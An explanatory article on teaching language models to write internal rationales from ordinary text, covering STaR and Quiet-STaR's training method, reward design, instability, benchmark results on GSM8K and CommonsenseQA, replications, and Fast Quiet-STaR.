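# Learning to Generate Internal Rationales from Ordinary Text

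## What does it mean to learn reasoning from ordinary text?

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Most of its training consists of making these predictions on very large collections of documents. Many developers then teach the model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, usually with questions that have known answers. A smaller line of research tries to teach reasoning from the documents themselves. The model writes a short private passage partway through an ordinary document, and training favours passages that make the document's real continuation easier to predict. Researchers call such a passage a *thought*, a *rationale* or a *chain of thought*.

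Mathematical writing is a good place to see why anyone would expect this to work. Here is a textbook-style proof about odd numbers:

> Let n = 2k + 1. Then n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). Hence n² − 1 is divisible by 8.

The algebra on the page only gives a factor of 4. To get 8, the reader has to supply a step the author left out. Since k and k + 1 are consecutive integers, one of them is even and contributes another factor of 2. A reader who covers the last character and tries to guess it will probably say 4 unless they work out that step. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) take the view that nearly all writing leaves reasoning unstated, from the gaps in a proof to what the people in a conversation assume about each other.

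### Scoring a prediction

Models read and predict text in *tokens*, each usually a word or part of a word. In *next-token prediction*, the standard pretraining task, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position, and training raises the probability of the token that really follows. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) write the quantity to maximise as a sum over all positions t:

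log P(x₁ | x₀) + log P(x₂ | x₀, x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₀, …, x_{T−1})

Each term is a *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

Suppose that after "divisible by" a model gives 4 a probability of 0.70, 8 a probability of 0.20, and everything else 0.10 in total. The document continues with 8, so the log-likelihood is ln 0.20, or −1.61. If the model's context included the missing step and the model gave 8 a probability of 0.80, the log-likelihood would be −0.22.

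Papers often report the same quantity with the sign flipped, as *cross-entropy*. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) defines the cross-entropy between a true distribution p and a model's distribution q as the average of −log q(x) when x is drawn from p. In a real document only one token comes next, so p gives that token probability 1. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) show that all the other terms are then zero, so the cross-entropy is minus the log of the probability the model gave the correct token. In the example, this loss falls from 1.61 to 0.22.

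### Using the document as the answer key

The direct ancestor of these methods, the Self-Taught Reasoner or STaR (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), still needed a dataset of questions. The researchers started with a 6-billion-parameter model and about ten worked examples, and had the model write a rationale and an answer for each question. They discarded every rationale that ended in a wrong answer, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the process until the model stopped improving. When the model failed on a question, they showed it the right answer and had it write a rationale leading to that answer. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. Nobody checked whether the rationales were sound. STaR relies on the assumption that reasoning which reaches the right answer tends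 to be better reasoning, and every method built on it relies on some version of the same assumption.

STaR can only learn from questions with known answers. Good question sets take careful work to compile, and they cover a small part of the reasoning people do. Dong and colleagues see the same limit in later reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, because there is too little such data for general pretraining.

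Ordinary text gets around the shortage because any position in a document can serve as a question, with the text that follows as the answer. In one example from the Quiet-STaR paper, the model is reading a web page on magnesium nitride. After the words "magnesium nitride can be", it generates a thought that starts to write out the reaction of magnesium with nitrogen. This helps it predict that the page will next describe heating the metal.

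A document is a less precise answer key than a maths dataset, though, because an arithmetic problem has one right answer, while a sentence usually has several acceptable continuations. Dong and colleagues print a thought in which their model lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as words that might follow "we can go over some". All three are sensible, but at most one matches the document.

With answer keys out of the way, the general objective is short. Take a document, split it at some point, let the model generate a thought from the earlier part, and adjust the model to maximise the average of

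log p(later text | earlier text, thought)

When the later text has several tokens, their log-likelihoods are summed. Each one is computed as if the model had already produced the true tokens before it, which is called *teacher forcing*.

### Why an ideal model would gain nothing

Zelikman and colleagues concede in the Quiet-STaR paper that, in principle, a thought "provides no advantage over an optimal language model", meaning one that already assigns exactly the right probabilities to text. The thought comes from the earlier text alone, so it adds no new evidence about what the author wrote next.

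For example, if 70% of all documents that reach exactly this point in the proof continue with 8 and 30% with 4, the ideal model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and its average loss is 0.61. A thought that pushed the model to 0.8 and 0.2 would lower the loss on documents that continue with 8 but raise the average loss to 0.64, because the true frequencies give the lowest possible average.

So thoughts can help only because real models fall short of the ideal. Researchers have proposed two quite different shortcomings that could explain the benefit.

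Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. This limits how much computation they can do before producing the next token, and the limit is the same whether that token is obvious or depends on ten steps of working. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, show that when a transformer answers directly, its depth bounds the number of steps it can carry out one after another, and that writing T intermediate tokens raises the bound to T. Each written token becomes input for another pass through all the layers.

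He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this on a problem with a known limit, multiplying a long list of group elements, such as rearrangements of five objects, where the order of multiplication matters. Small transformers that wrote down the running product solved every length from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the written chain, the same models' accuracy fell to chance. Without their chains, published reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy on competition-style maths.

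This is strong evidence that long chains add computational power. It is weaker evidence about a short thought in the middle of a web page, because the proofs concern chains that grow with the problem. He and colleagues show that running a model a constant number of extra times leaves it in the same limited complexity class. Li and colleagues find that even a number of steps growing with the logarithm of the input length adds nothing in one of their settings. These results apply to inputs of unlimited length, and real documents are finite, so a dozen extra passes probably do help, though the proofs don't establish this.

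The other candidate has to do with what training text contains. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, ask what happens with a question like "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France gives the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages put the two together. A model that has rarely seen A beside C gives a poor estimate of P(C | A). It may still have good estimates for both links, and it can combine them by summing over the intermediate B:

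P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A)

Writing "the capital of France is Paris" before answering turns one hard estimate into two easy ones, because text, like a person's life, covers a small cluster of related things at a time. Prystawski and colleagues call this clustering the *locality of experience*.

Researchers tested the idea on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables with known probabilistic links. They trained a small transformer on a million samples from one world. Each sample showed only a neighbourhood of linked variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. On those pairs, the model was more accurate when it wrote out values for other variables before answering. The benefit largely vanished when each sample showed nearly all the variables, and it also vanished when the researchers supplied irrelevant variables as the intermediate steps. For pairs that had appeared together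 in training, direct answers were already almost perfect.

That last result implies that a model training on web text gains nothing from a thought where the text has already made the connection often enough. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds were very simple, and their models got no special training in writing thoughts. Still, the proof about odd numbers fits the pattern. It is common knowledge that one of any two neighbouring integers is even, but this fact seldom appears right beside the expression 4k(k + 1).

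### Learning which thoughts to keep

Next-token training works by imitation, making the model more likely to produce the token that comes next in the text. The text doesn't include the right thought, so the model has to try some thoughts and learn from how well they turn out. The standard tool is a *policy gradient*, a rule that makes a sampled output more likely in proportion to its reward. The "policy" is the model that generates the samples, and a *rollout* is one sampled thought, along with its prediction if there is one.

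In a simplified version of the earlier proof example, the model can produce only two thoughts after "divisible by", each half of the time. The reward is the log-likelihood of the true next token, 8.

| Thought | Probability of 8 afterwards | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One of k and k + 1 is even" | 0.80 | −0.22 | +1.04 |
| "There is a factor of 4 in front" | 0.10 | −2.30 | −1.04 |

A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of the rollouts it is compared with. That average is −1.26 here. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes each sampled thought more likely, by an amount proportional to the advantage. If the advantage is negative, the thought becomes less likely. If one adjustable score per thought sets the probabilities, a single step with a learning rate of 1 raises the useful thought's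 probability from 0.50 to about 0.74.

Subtracting the average reward matters because log-likelihoods are negative, so raw rewards would make whatever thought the model sampled less likely. Even if both rollouts produced the useful thought, the update would make it rarer. With the average subtracted, two identical rollouts each get an advantage of zero, and the update doesn't change their probability.

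STaR is a crude case of the same rule. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reward of 0 produces no update, which has the same effect as discarding the rationale. Zelikman and colleagues note this connection.

Several of the later methods use group-relative advantages in the style of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the expected reward, which GRPO doesn't need. GRPO also clips each update to limit how far a single high-reward output can move the model.

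The group has to be large enough to be informative. With only two rollouts, dividing by the population standard deviation always gives +1 and −1, however much better one thought was than the other. According to *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy-gradient losses, the quality of the estimate depends on the group size, the variation in rewards, and the formula used for the standard deviation. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 outputs per question, and Dong and colleagues used 8 per position in a text.

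### Four choices

Methods built on this recipe differ in who writes the thought, where it goes, what is rewarded, and whether the thought consists of words.

In most of these methods, the model being trained writes its own thoughts. The alternative is to have people or another model write thoughts into the corpus beforehand. Zelikman and colleagues object that human annotation is expensive, differs from the text the model would produce itself, and offers no clear path to problems harder than the annotators can solve.

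The amount of computation required largely determines where a method places thoughts. Quiet-STaR puts a thought after every token, so a page of 1,000 tokens with 16-token thoughts needs 16,000 generated tokens for one set of rollouts. Dong and colleagues use a small model to filter out positions that are easy to predict. Hatamizadeh and colleagues could in theory apply their reward at every position, but in their experiments they pick one random token per document.

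The reward can be all-or-nothing or graded. Under the rule of Dong and colleagues, the thought about even numbers earns 1 if the model then writes 8, and 0 if it writes anything else. Hatamizadeh and colleagues reward a thought by how much it improves the prediction compared with having no thought. Raising the probability of 8 from 0.20 to 0.80 earns ln 4, or 1.39, and the unhelpful thought, which lowers the probability to 0.10, earns −0.69. A graded reward can differ between two failed thoughts, whereas under the all-or-nothing rule a group of rollouts that all fail gives the model nothing to learn from, because they all earn 0.

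A thought need not contain words. Some researchers have inserted a learned "pause" token that only gives the model extra computation, and others run the additional steps in the network's hidden states. The argument from computation also applies to unreadable thoughts, since the proofs of He and colleagues hold whether or not a person could follow the chain. The locality argument gives more reason to use words, because the links that a thought has to join are ones the model learned from written text.

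## How does Quiet-STaR train a model to think after every token?

Quiet-STaR generates a thought after every token, the most demanding of the placements described so far. Most of the method is designed either to make this computationally feasible or to stop the thoughts from harming a model that already predicts text well. Zelikman and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B, an openly released model with about 7 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining on web pages. Most of their runs used OpenWebMath, a crawl that favours technical pages, because they expected more of its tokens to benefit from reasoning.

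Quiet-STaR trains a model in three steps. In the *think* step, the model writes short thoughts after every token of a passage. In the *talk* step, it blends the predictions it makes with and without each thought. The *learn* step then updates the model's parameters to make the more useful thoughts more likely.

### Think

A model normally writes one token at a time, and each new token takes another run of the network. Writing just one 12-token thought at each of 256 positions this way would take 3,072 runs.

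When a transformer reads a passage, it already predicts the next token at every position. Quiet-STaR uses these predictions to generate the first token of a thought for every position in a single run.

The paper illustrates this with a passage of four tokens: a marker for the start of the text, then "the", "cat" and "sat". Sampling one next token after each gives "yes", "orange", "saw" and "down". Each plausibly follows the text up to that point, as in "the orange" or "the cat sat down". But the samples belong to four different continuations, so "yes orange saw down" makes no sense as a sequence. When the model next runs, it has to extend each continuation without using the samples from the others.

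Transformers pass information between tokens through a mechanism called attention, and an *attention mask* lists which tokens each token may draw on. After the first round of sampling, the mask for the new tokens looks like this:

| New token | (start) | the | cat | sat | yes | orange | saw | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | | |
| orange | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | |
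| saw | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | |
| down | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ |

The left half of the mask applies the usual rule that a token can use the text before it. The right half is a diagonal, so each thought token can use itself but nothing from the neighbouring thoughts. In the next run, the model processes all four new tokens together, samples the second token of each thought, and adds another diagonal to the mask. It keeps its earlier computations in memory, so it doesn't have to reprocess the passage.

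Each run now adds one token to every thought, so twelve-token thoughts at 256 positions take about a dozen runs. The model still generates just as many thought tokens, so the computation per token of text remains high. Memory also limits how long the thoughts can get. Each thought token depends only on the tokens on its own branch, so Zelikman and colleagues suggest computing only the diagonal when comparing an old set of thought tokens with a new one. For a 256-token passage, this takes 256 comparisons instead of 65,536.

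Because of the mask, a thought after "sat" can draw on the text and on its own earlier tokens, but not on the thought after "cat". Anything the model works out in one thought is therefore lost at the next token unless the model works it out again or it appears in the text. The extra step-by-step computation from thoughts is limited to the length of a single thought and doesn't accumulate over a page.

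The algorithm always inserts two new tokens to mark where a thought starts and ends, so the model never has to choose them. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and training has to find good values for the new ones. Zelikman and colleagues started both as copies of the em dash's embedding, because writers often use a dash to mark a pause or an aside and the model has already learned what usually follows one. They also sped up learning for these two embeddings. Their intuition is that the start token puts the model into a "thinking mode" and the end token returns it to predicting the document.

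The researchers set the length of the thoughts in advance, and the model can't end a thought early or extend it. In the magnesium nitride example, the thought ends right after the arrow in the chemical equation, before the product of the reaction.

### Talk

Mistral 7B had not been trained on documents with thoughts inserted in them, so at first a thought makes its predictions worse. To limit this effect, Quiet-STaR also keeps the prediction the model would have made without the thought, and a small extra network called the *mixing head* determines how to combine the two.

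The mixing head works on *hidden states*, the vectors of numbers inside the transformer from which it computes its next-token probabilities. It takes the hidden state at the end-of-thought token and the hidden state of the original text token, joined into one long vector, and passes them through three layers. The output is a single number, w. In the algorithm as Zelikman and colleagues write it out, the blend is

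log p_talk = w · log p_without + (1 − w) · log p_with

where "without" and "with" refer to the thought. Here w = 1 switches the thought off. The paper's prose describes the weight the other way round, as the extent to which the model uses the prediction made after the thought. Other groups have followed both versions. Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Quiet-STaR*, who re-ran the method before developing a faster variant, print the formula as above. The third-party port of the code by Crystalcareai, in *Quiet-Star-Custom / modeling_quiet.py*, multiplies w by the hidden state after the thought and 1 − w by the one without it. Training can learn either version equally well, so this matters only to someone interpreting a particular value of w. From here on, *thought weight* means the share given to the prediction made after the thought, so a thought weight of 0 means the model ignores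 the thought.

In the proof from the previous section, the probabilities of 8, 4 and everything else were 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 without a thought. Suppose that after the useful thought they are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Quiet-STaR blends the two sets of probabilities on a logarithmic scale, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With a thought weight of 0.5, and treating "everything else" as a single token, the blended probability of 8 is about 0.50.

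In Crystalcareai's port, the weights in the last layer of the mixing head start at zero, so the thought weight also starts at zero. The model therefore begins training with the same predictions it made before, and thoughts affect those predictions only as the head learns to give them weight.

The mixing head reads the end of the thought, so it can only weigh a thought after the model has generated it, and a useless thought takes as much compute as a good one. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that a head placed before the thought could let the model skip it. They expect this to be harder to learn, because telling whether an existing thought is useful is easier than predicting whether a future one will be.

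### Learn: scoring several true tokens

Zelikman and colleagues score each thought by how well the model then predicts the next several tokens of the actual text. Scoring only the next token would be simplest, but they wanted the score to depend less on that exact word and more on the meaning of what follows.

The magnesium page shows the difference. After "magnesium nitride can be", the document continues "formed by heating the metal". Suppose, for simplicity, that each word is one token and that two thoughts lead to these probabilities for the true words:

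| Thought | formed | by | heating | the | Log-likelihood of "formed" | Log-likelihood of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the reaction | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −1.20 | −3.43 |
| Off the subject | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −1.20 | −4.82 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Neither thought makes "formed" easier to guess, so a score based on that word alone doesn't show which one is useful. The useful thought only improves the prediction two words later.

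To get from the thought to the later words, Zelikman and colleagues used teacher forcing, which places the document's own words after the end of the thought. The model could instead have written its own continuation, and the algorithm could have scored the document's later tokens against it. They rejected this option partly because it would teach the model to attend less to the text in front of it. For example, if the model wrote "burned" where the page has "formed", it would be trained to expect "by heating the" after "burned".

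The mixing head computes a separate weight for each of these later tokens. All the predictions on one branch depend on the same thought. When the model scores "heating" in the table above, it has the thought that followed "be" and the true words in between, but no thoughts after "formed" or "by". The model therefore scores a word in the document several times, once for each earlier thought whose branch includes it.

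With 12-token thoughts, scoring several tokens ahead instead of one raised accuracy by 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA and by 0.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The GSM8K gain amounts to three questions in a thousand, so the evidence for scoring further ahead comes mostly from CommonsenseQA. Scoring more than two tokens ahead did not improve accuracy further, although the thoughts looked more coherent to the researchers.

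### Learn: the reward

Quiet-STaR samples several thoughts at each position and rewards each one for doing better than the group. In the paper's notation, the reward for thought j is

r_j = log p_talk(true next tokens) − log p̄_talk(true next tokens)

The first term is the log-likelihood of the true tokens after thought j, computed from the mixing head's blended predictions. The bar in the second term denotes an average over the thoughts sampled at that position. Because that average is already subtracted, what Zelikman and colleagues call a reward is what the previous section called an advantage.

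It isn't entirely clear whether the bar averages the true tokens' probabilities across thoughts or their log-likelihoods. In the formula, the bar sits over p, inside the logarithm, which suggests averaging the probabilities first. In the related-work section, however, the researchers write that they "simply subtract the mean reward", which suggests averaging the log-likelihoods. Huang and colleagues also describe the baseline as the mean log-likelihood across thoughts, although they reprint the same formula. The two readings give different rewards if, for example, the true tokens have log-likelihoods of −2.0 after one thought and −3.0 after another. Their probabilities are e^−2 = 0.135 and e^−3 = 0.050, which average 0.093. The logarithm of that average is −2.38, so the rewards are +0.38 and −0.62. Averaging the log-likelihoods instead gives −2.5, so the rewards are +0.5 and −0.5.

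With two thoughts, both readings reward the same one and differ only in how much. With three, they can reward different thoughts. If the log-likelihoods are −1, −2 and −4, their average is −2.33, so the middle thought gets a reward of +0.33. If the probabilities are averaged instead, the result is 0.174, whose logarithm is −1.75, so the middle thought gets −0.25. Averaging probabilities always gives a baseline at least as high, because it gives more weight to the best thoughts.

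The sign matters a great deal here, because Quiet-STaR discards negative rewards. The update for each thought is

gradient of the REINFORCE loss = −r_j · [1 if r_j > 0, otherwise 0] · gradient of log p(thought j | earlier text, start token)

In the example with two thoughts, the model becomes more likely to write the first, and the second contributes nothing to the update. The second still becomes slightly less likely, because the probabilities of all possible thoughts add up to 1. In the example with three thoughts, the middle one is reinforced under one reading and ignored under the other.

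Zelikman and colleagues say they dropped negative rewards because training was more stable without them, and they acknowledge that this may introduce some bias. For example, if a habit of thought helps a lot on some pages and hurts just as much on others, its positive and negative rewards would roughly cancel out. With only positive rewards, the habit is reinforced when it helps but not penalised when it hurts, so training can favour erratic thoughts over steady ones.

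In the formula, the log-probability of a thought is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in the thought gets the same reward, whether it was part of the useful step or filler.

The team also tried a simpler reward, the prediction loss without a thought minus the loss with one. It needs only one thought per position and was a strong baseline, but sampling several thoughts beat it by about 0.5 points on GSM8K and 3 points on CommonsenseQA. Sampling three or four thoughts instead of two added only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

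### Learn: the next-token loss

The full update adds a second loss, which is ordinary next-token training applied to the blended prediction:

L_NLL = −log p_talk(true next tokens)

At each step, the algorithm sums the gradients of the two losses over every position in the passage and moves the parameters by the learning rate times that sum.

The next-token loss trains the model to make better use of the thought it has, and trains the mixing head to weigh that thought correctly. Because a sampled word is a discrete choice, this loss can't train the model to write a different thought, so Quiet-STaR uses REINFORCE to train which thoughts the model writes. The next-token loss also keeps training the model to predict text without thoughts, since that prediction is part of the blend.

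Quiet-STaR is partly ordinary continued pretraining, so a model trained this way on technical web pages might improve at maths even if its thoughts were useless. To account for this, Zelikman and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same pages without thoughts.

### Settings

The paper's appendix gives these settings for the experiments on Mistral 7B:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Text per example | A random span of 256 tokens, padded if the document is shorter |
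| Batch size | 8 |
| Optimiser | AdamW, with 20 warm-up steps and a weight decay of 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 1e-6 (one millionth) |
| Gradient weight on the start and end tokens | 1e2 (100) |
| Policy weight, the multiplier on the REINFORCE loss | 1e6 (one million) |
| Temperature | 1 for sampling thoughts, 3 for computing the REINFORCE loss |
| Hardware | One machine with eight H100 processors, each with 80 GB of memory |

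Training used very little text. Huang and colleagues copied these settings and trained Quiet-STaR for 100 steps, or 100 × 8 × 256 = 204,800 tokens of documents, which they report as about 0.2 million. When they tried 150 steps, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at around step 100 and then fell. They also got the recipe to work on a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, with a higher learning rate of 8e-6.

The policy weight is much larger than the learning rate, but its size is hard to interpret by itself. It sets the balance between the REINFORCE loss and the next-token loss, and that balance also depends on how the code averages each loss.

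Multiplying the gradients of the start and end token embeddings by a constant 100 barely changes AdamW's steps, because AdamW divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Crystalcareai's port avoids this problem by storing the two embeddings in a scaled-down form and scaling them back up whenever the model uses them, so a step of the usual size in the stored numbers becomes a much larger step in the embedding itself.

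*Temperature* controls how evenly a model spreads its probability. The model divides its raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature of 3 gives a flatter distribution. One effect of using 3 in the REINFORCE loss is a larger gradient where the model is already nearly certain. If a model chooses between two tokens and gives one a probability of 0.99, the gradient that would make that token even more likely is tiny. At a temperature of 3, the probability falls to 0.82 and the gradient is about six times larger.

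After training, the model writes one thought before each new token, always choosing the most likely thought token, and predicts only the next token. The Mistral 7B checkpoint that ezelikman released as *quietstar 8 ahead* writes eight thought tokens for every token of output.

### Why the training is unstable

Quiet-STaR rewards a thought based on the prediction it leads to. Because that prediction passes through a mixing head that is still being trained, the same thought can receive very different rewards at different points in training.

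In the proof example, the two thoughts led to probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10 for 8. Suppose that after the unhelpful thought, the model gives 4 a probability of 0.85. The table shows the results for four values of the thought weight, assuming that both thoughts get the same weight and that the baseline is the average log-likelihood.

| Thought weight | Log-likelihood of 8, useful thought | Log-likelihood of 8, unhelpful thought | Reward for the useful thought |
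|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −1.09 | −1.77 | +0.34 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.94 | +0.63 |
| 1 | −0.22 | −2.30 | +1.04 |

In the top row, the model generates exactly the right thought but learns nothing from it, because the mixing head gives both thoughts a weight of 0. Zelikman and colleagues note that this can happen even when a thought would allow a perfect prediction.

This creates a circular problem, since the head learns to give weight to thoughts only when they improve predictions, and thoughts are rewarded for improving predictions only when the head gives them weight. The next-token loss can break the circle. Even at a thought weight of zero, a small increase in the weight would change the probability of the true token, so the loss can indicate which way to adjust the head. But if the head learns to ignore thoughts too early, the model may never discover better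 ones. Zelikman and colleagues describe this as an *exploration-exploitation* trade-off, the choice in reinforcement learning between trying new actions and relying on those that already work.

The Quiet-STaR researchers tried several other designs before settling on this one. They describe the failures briefly, without figures, and for only one 7-billion-parameter model, so their account doesn't rule these designs out in general.

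In one attempt to avoid REINFORCE, the researchers tried to let gradients flow through the sampling of the thought itself. They used the *Gumbel-Softmax* trick, which replaces a random choice of token with a smooth approximation that has a gradient. They combined it with a *straight-through* estimator, which uses a definite token to compute the prediction and the smooth version to compute the gradient. But the gradient has to pass back through every token choice in the thought, and in their experiments it vanished. If each step halved the gradient, for example, only 1/4,096 of it would be left after twelve steps.

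Value functions, the learned estimates of expected reward that GRPO omits, did no better. Zelikman and colleagues report that their preliminary attempts to use them were not promising. In Quiet-STaR, the reward for the same thought at the same place shifts whenever the mixing head changes, as the table shows, so the estimates go out of date.

They also tried giving the model separate output layers for generating thoughts and for predicting the document, which seems natural because private notes and web pages are different kinds of text. They tested single linear layers and small multi-layer networks, both initialized to add nothing to the model's usual output. In every case, training was too unstable for the model to learn. The researchers concluded that training becomes less stable as the route from the model's output to its next-token prediction becomes more complicated. In the final design,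 thoughts and document predictions use the same output layer, and the mixing head only weighs the prediction made with a thought against the one made without it.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried removing the mixing head, so that the model always used the prediction made after the thought. The model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, and its performance on reasoning tests didn't improve. This is probably because early thoughts are mostly noise and the model still has access to the preceding text, so the easiest way to reduce the next-token loss is to ignore them. With a mixing head, the model can give a bad thought a low weight in one place without learning to disregard thoughts everywhere.

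## How much did Quiet-STaR improve the model?

With the mixing head in place, training raised the model's scores on reasoning tests. In 2024, Zelikman and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K before and after Quiet-STaR training. The tests were *zero-shot*, meaning the prompts contained no worked examples, and the researchers never trained the model on questions from either benchmark. They also trained a version on C4, a general web corpus often used for pretraining, using 16-token thoughts and scoring four true tokens after each.

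| Training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (Mistral 7B as released) | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| Quiet-STaR on C4 | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | 10.9% | 47.2% |

The gains from C4 are roughly half those from OpenWebMath. This fits the researchers' expectation that technical pages contain more tokens worth thinking about.

### Answering without working

Scores of 6% and 11% look very low for school-level word problems, but the model had to answer straight after the question, with no written working. In one GSM8K question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to give the answer, 18, without first writing out (16 − 3 − 4) × 2. The trained model did generate a short thought before each token of its answer, but the thoughts it generated while reading the question couldn't help, because each one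 affects only the prediction that follows it.

The same Mistral 7B does several times better when it writes out its working, as models usually do on this benchmark. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports that it scored 48% on a set of original GSM8K questions in an earlier study and 38% in a re-run. The ten-point gap also shows how much the details of a test can change a score.

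The "accuracy" in the table may be a probability rather than a count of right answers. Zelikman and colleagues compute the probability of the correct answer, given that the model produces one of the allowed answers. Huang and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, write this as the probability of the correct answer divided by the total probability of the allowed answers. Suppose a model gives the five letters of a CommonsenseQA question probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and the third letter is correct. The five add up to 0.50, so the model scores 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. A model that spreads its probability evenly across the five letters scores 20%.

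On this measure, a model can improve by assigning more probability to correct answers it already ranked first, without picking the right letter more often. The Quiet-STaR paper's wording also fits the more common method of counting how often the most likely letter is correct, so it isn't certain which measure the original figures use.

### What the gain depended on

Accuracy rose with the length of the thoughts. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-ran the method on Mistral 7B. With 8, 12 and 16 thought tokens, the model got 7.2%, 8.4% and 9.8% on GSM8K, and 39.3%, 43.4% and 45.3% on CommonsenseQA. The 16-token run also scored predictions of eight true tokens ahead instead of four, so thought length may not account for all of the gain from 12 to 16 tokens.

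Longer training didn't always help. Several of the accuracy curves in the original experiments eventually fell, as GSM8K accuracy did after about 100 steps in the re-run. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the role of the thoughts drifts during training because nothing in the training objective ties them to the benchmark questions. Thoughts are rewarded for helping the model predict web pages, and such thoughts needn't help with word problems. The results therefore depend on when training stops, and if researchers choose that point by looking at benchmark accuracy, the reported score will be somewhat inflated.

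The design choices from the previous section mattered more on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, sampling several thoughts and scoring several tokens ahead each added about 3 points, compared with a total gain of 11. On GSM8K, each added at most about half a point, compared with a total gain of 5. Half a point is less than the gap between the two teams' scores for the unmodified Mistral 7B, which were 5.9% and 4.9%.

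The headline gains are all relative to Mistral 7B as released. Zelikman and colleagues also plotted results for a model trained on the same data without thoughts, and redrew the curves to adjust for the computation that thoughts use. On ordinary text, thoughts barely changed the average prediction and mostly helped with a small share of difficult tokens.

### With written working

Quiet-STaR can also run while a model writes out its reasoning, so that the model thinks silently before each word it writes. To test this, Zelikman and colleagues gave a model trained with 8-token thoughts the prompt "Let's think step by step," sampled eight solutions to each GSM8K question, and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 40.6% without Quiet-STaR to 47.7% with it.

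The researchers used only 128 questions, so the rise amounts to 61 correct answers instead of 52. Assuming both models answered the same questions, the strength of the evidence depends on how often one was right and the other wrong, which the paper doesn't report. If that happened on 17 questions and the Quiet-STaR model was right on 13 of them, a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. If it happened on more questions, a nine-question lead would be more likely to arise by chance.

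The paper also includes five solutions from each of three models to the question about Janet's ducks. The original Mistral 7B reached the correct answer, 18, once, and so did the model trained on OpenWebMath without thoughts. The Quiet-STaR model reached it four times, and in its one failed attempt it kept repeating the expression 16 − 3 − 4 without working it out. Its solutions were mostly short statements that took one fact at a time, while one of the OpenWebMath model's solutions turned into a rambling classroom dialogue. This is only one question, but it suggests that the silent thoughts might help keep the visible working on track.

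### Has anyone repeated the result?

Nobody appears to have published a dedicated replication of Quiet-STaR. The closest is a re-run by Huang and colleagues, who needed a baseline for their own method. On Mistral 7B, they measured gains of 4.9 points on GSM8K and 9.9 on CommonsenseQA, against 5.0 and 10.9 in the original. They had little reason to overstate the gains from a method they were trying to beat, so this is good evidence that the direct-answer gains are real. However, their results table compares Quiet-STaR only with the released model, not with one trained on the same text without thoughts.

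Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that they tried Quiet-STaR on only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and never used it to train a model from scratch. They predicted that a better starting model would gain disproportionately more. In the re-run, Quiet-STaR raised Qwen2.5 7B's scores by 6.1 points on GSM8K and 14.1 on CommonsenseQA, and that model starts well ahead of Mistral 7B. This fits the prediction, though Qwen2.5 7B is no larger than Mistral 7B and the re-run team trained it with a higher learning rate. Training from scratch remains untested in both papers.

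Abdelhameed and Halim (2024) report a much larger gain in *Inference Scaling vs Reasoning*. They tested Mistral 7B on 128 GSM8K questions, taking a majority vote over six answers. Accuracy was 10.2% without Quiet-STaR and 32.0% with it, while the running time rose from 52 to 555 seconds. But the baseline looks wrong. Huang and colleagues got 43.3% from the unmodified Mistral 7B with six votes, which is higher than even the Quiet-STaR score here. Something in the set-up, perhaps the prompt or the 384-token context, probably lowered the baseline. Abdelhameed and Halim also complain that the documentation for running Quiet-STaR was incomplete, and their result can't be used to estimate the size of the real gain.

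A public code repository reimplements the method of Zelikman and colleagues and is set up to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Its page gives no benchmark results.

### Fast Quiet-STaR

Quiet-STaR is slow. With 16-token thoughts, Mistral 7B takes 0.738 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 0.028 seconds without thoughts. Training with shorter thoughts saves time but loses much of the benefit. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues published Fast Quiet-STaR as a way to shorten the thoughts with less loss of accuracy, and then to remove them altogether.

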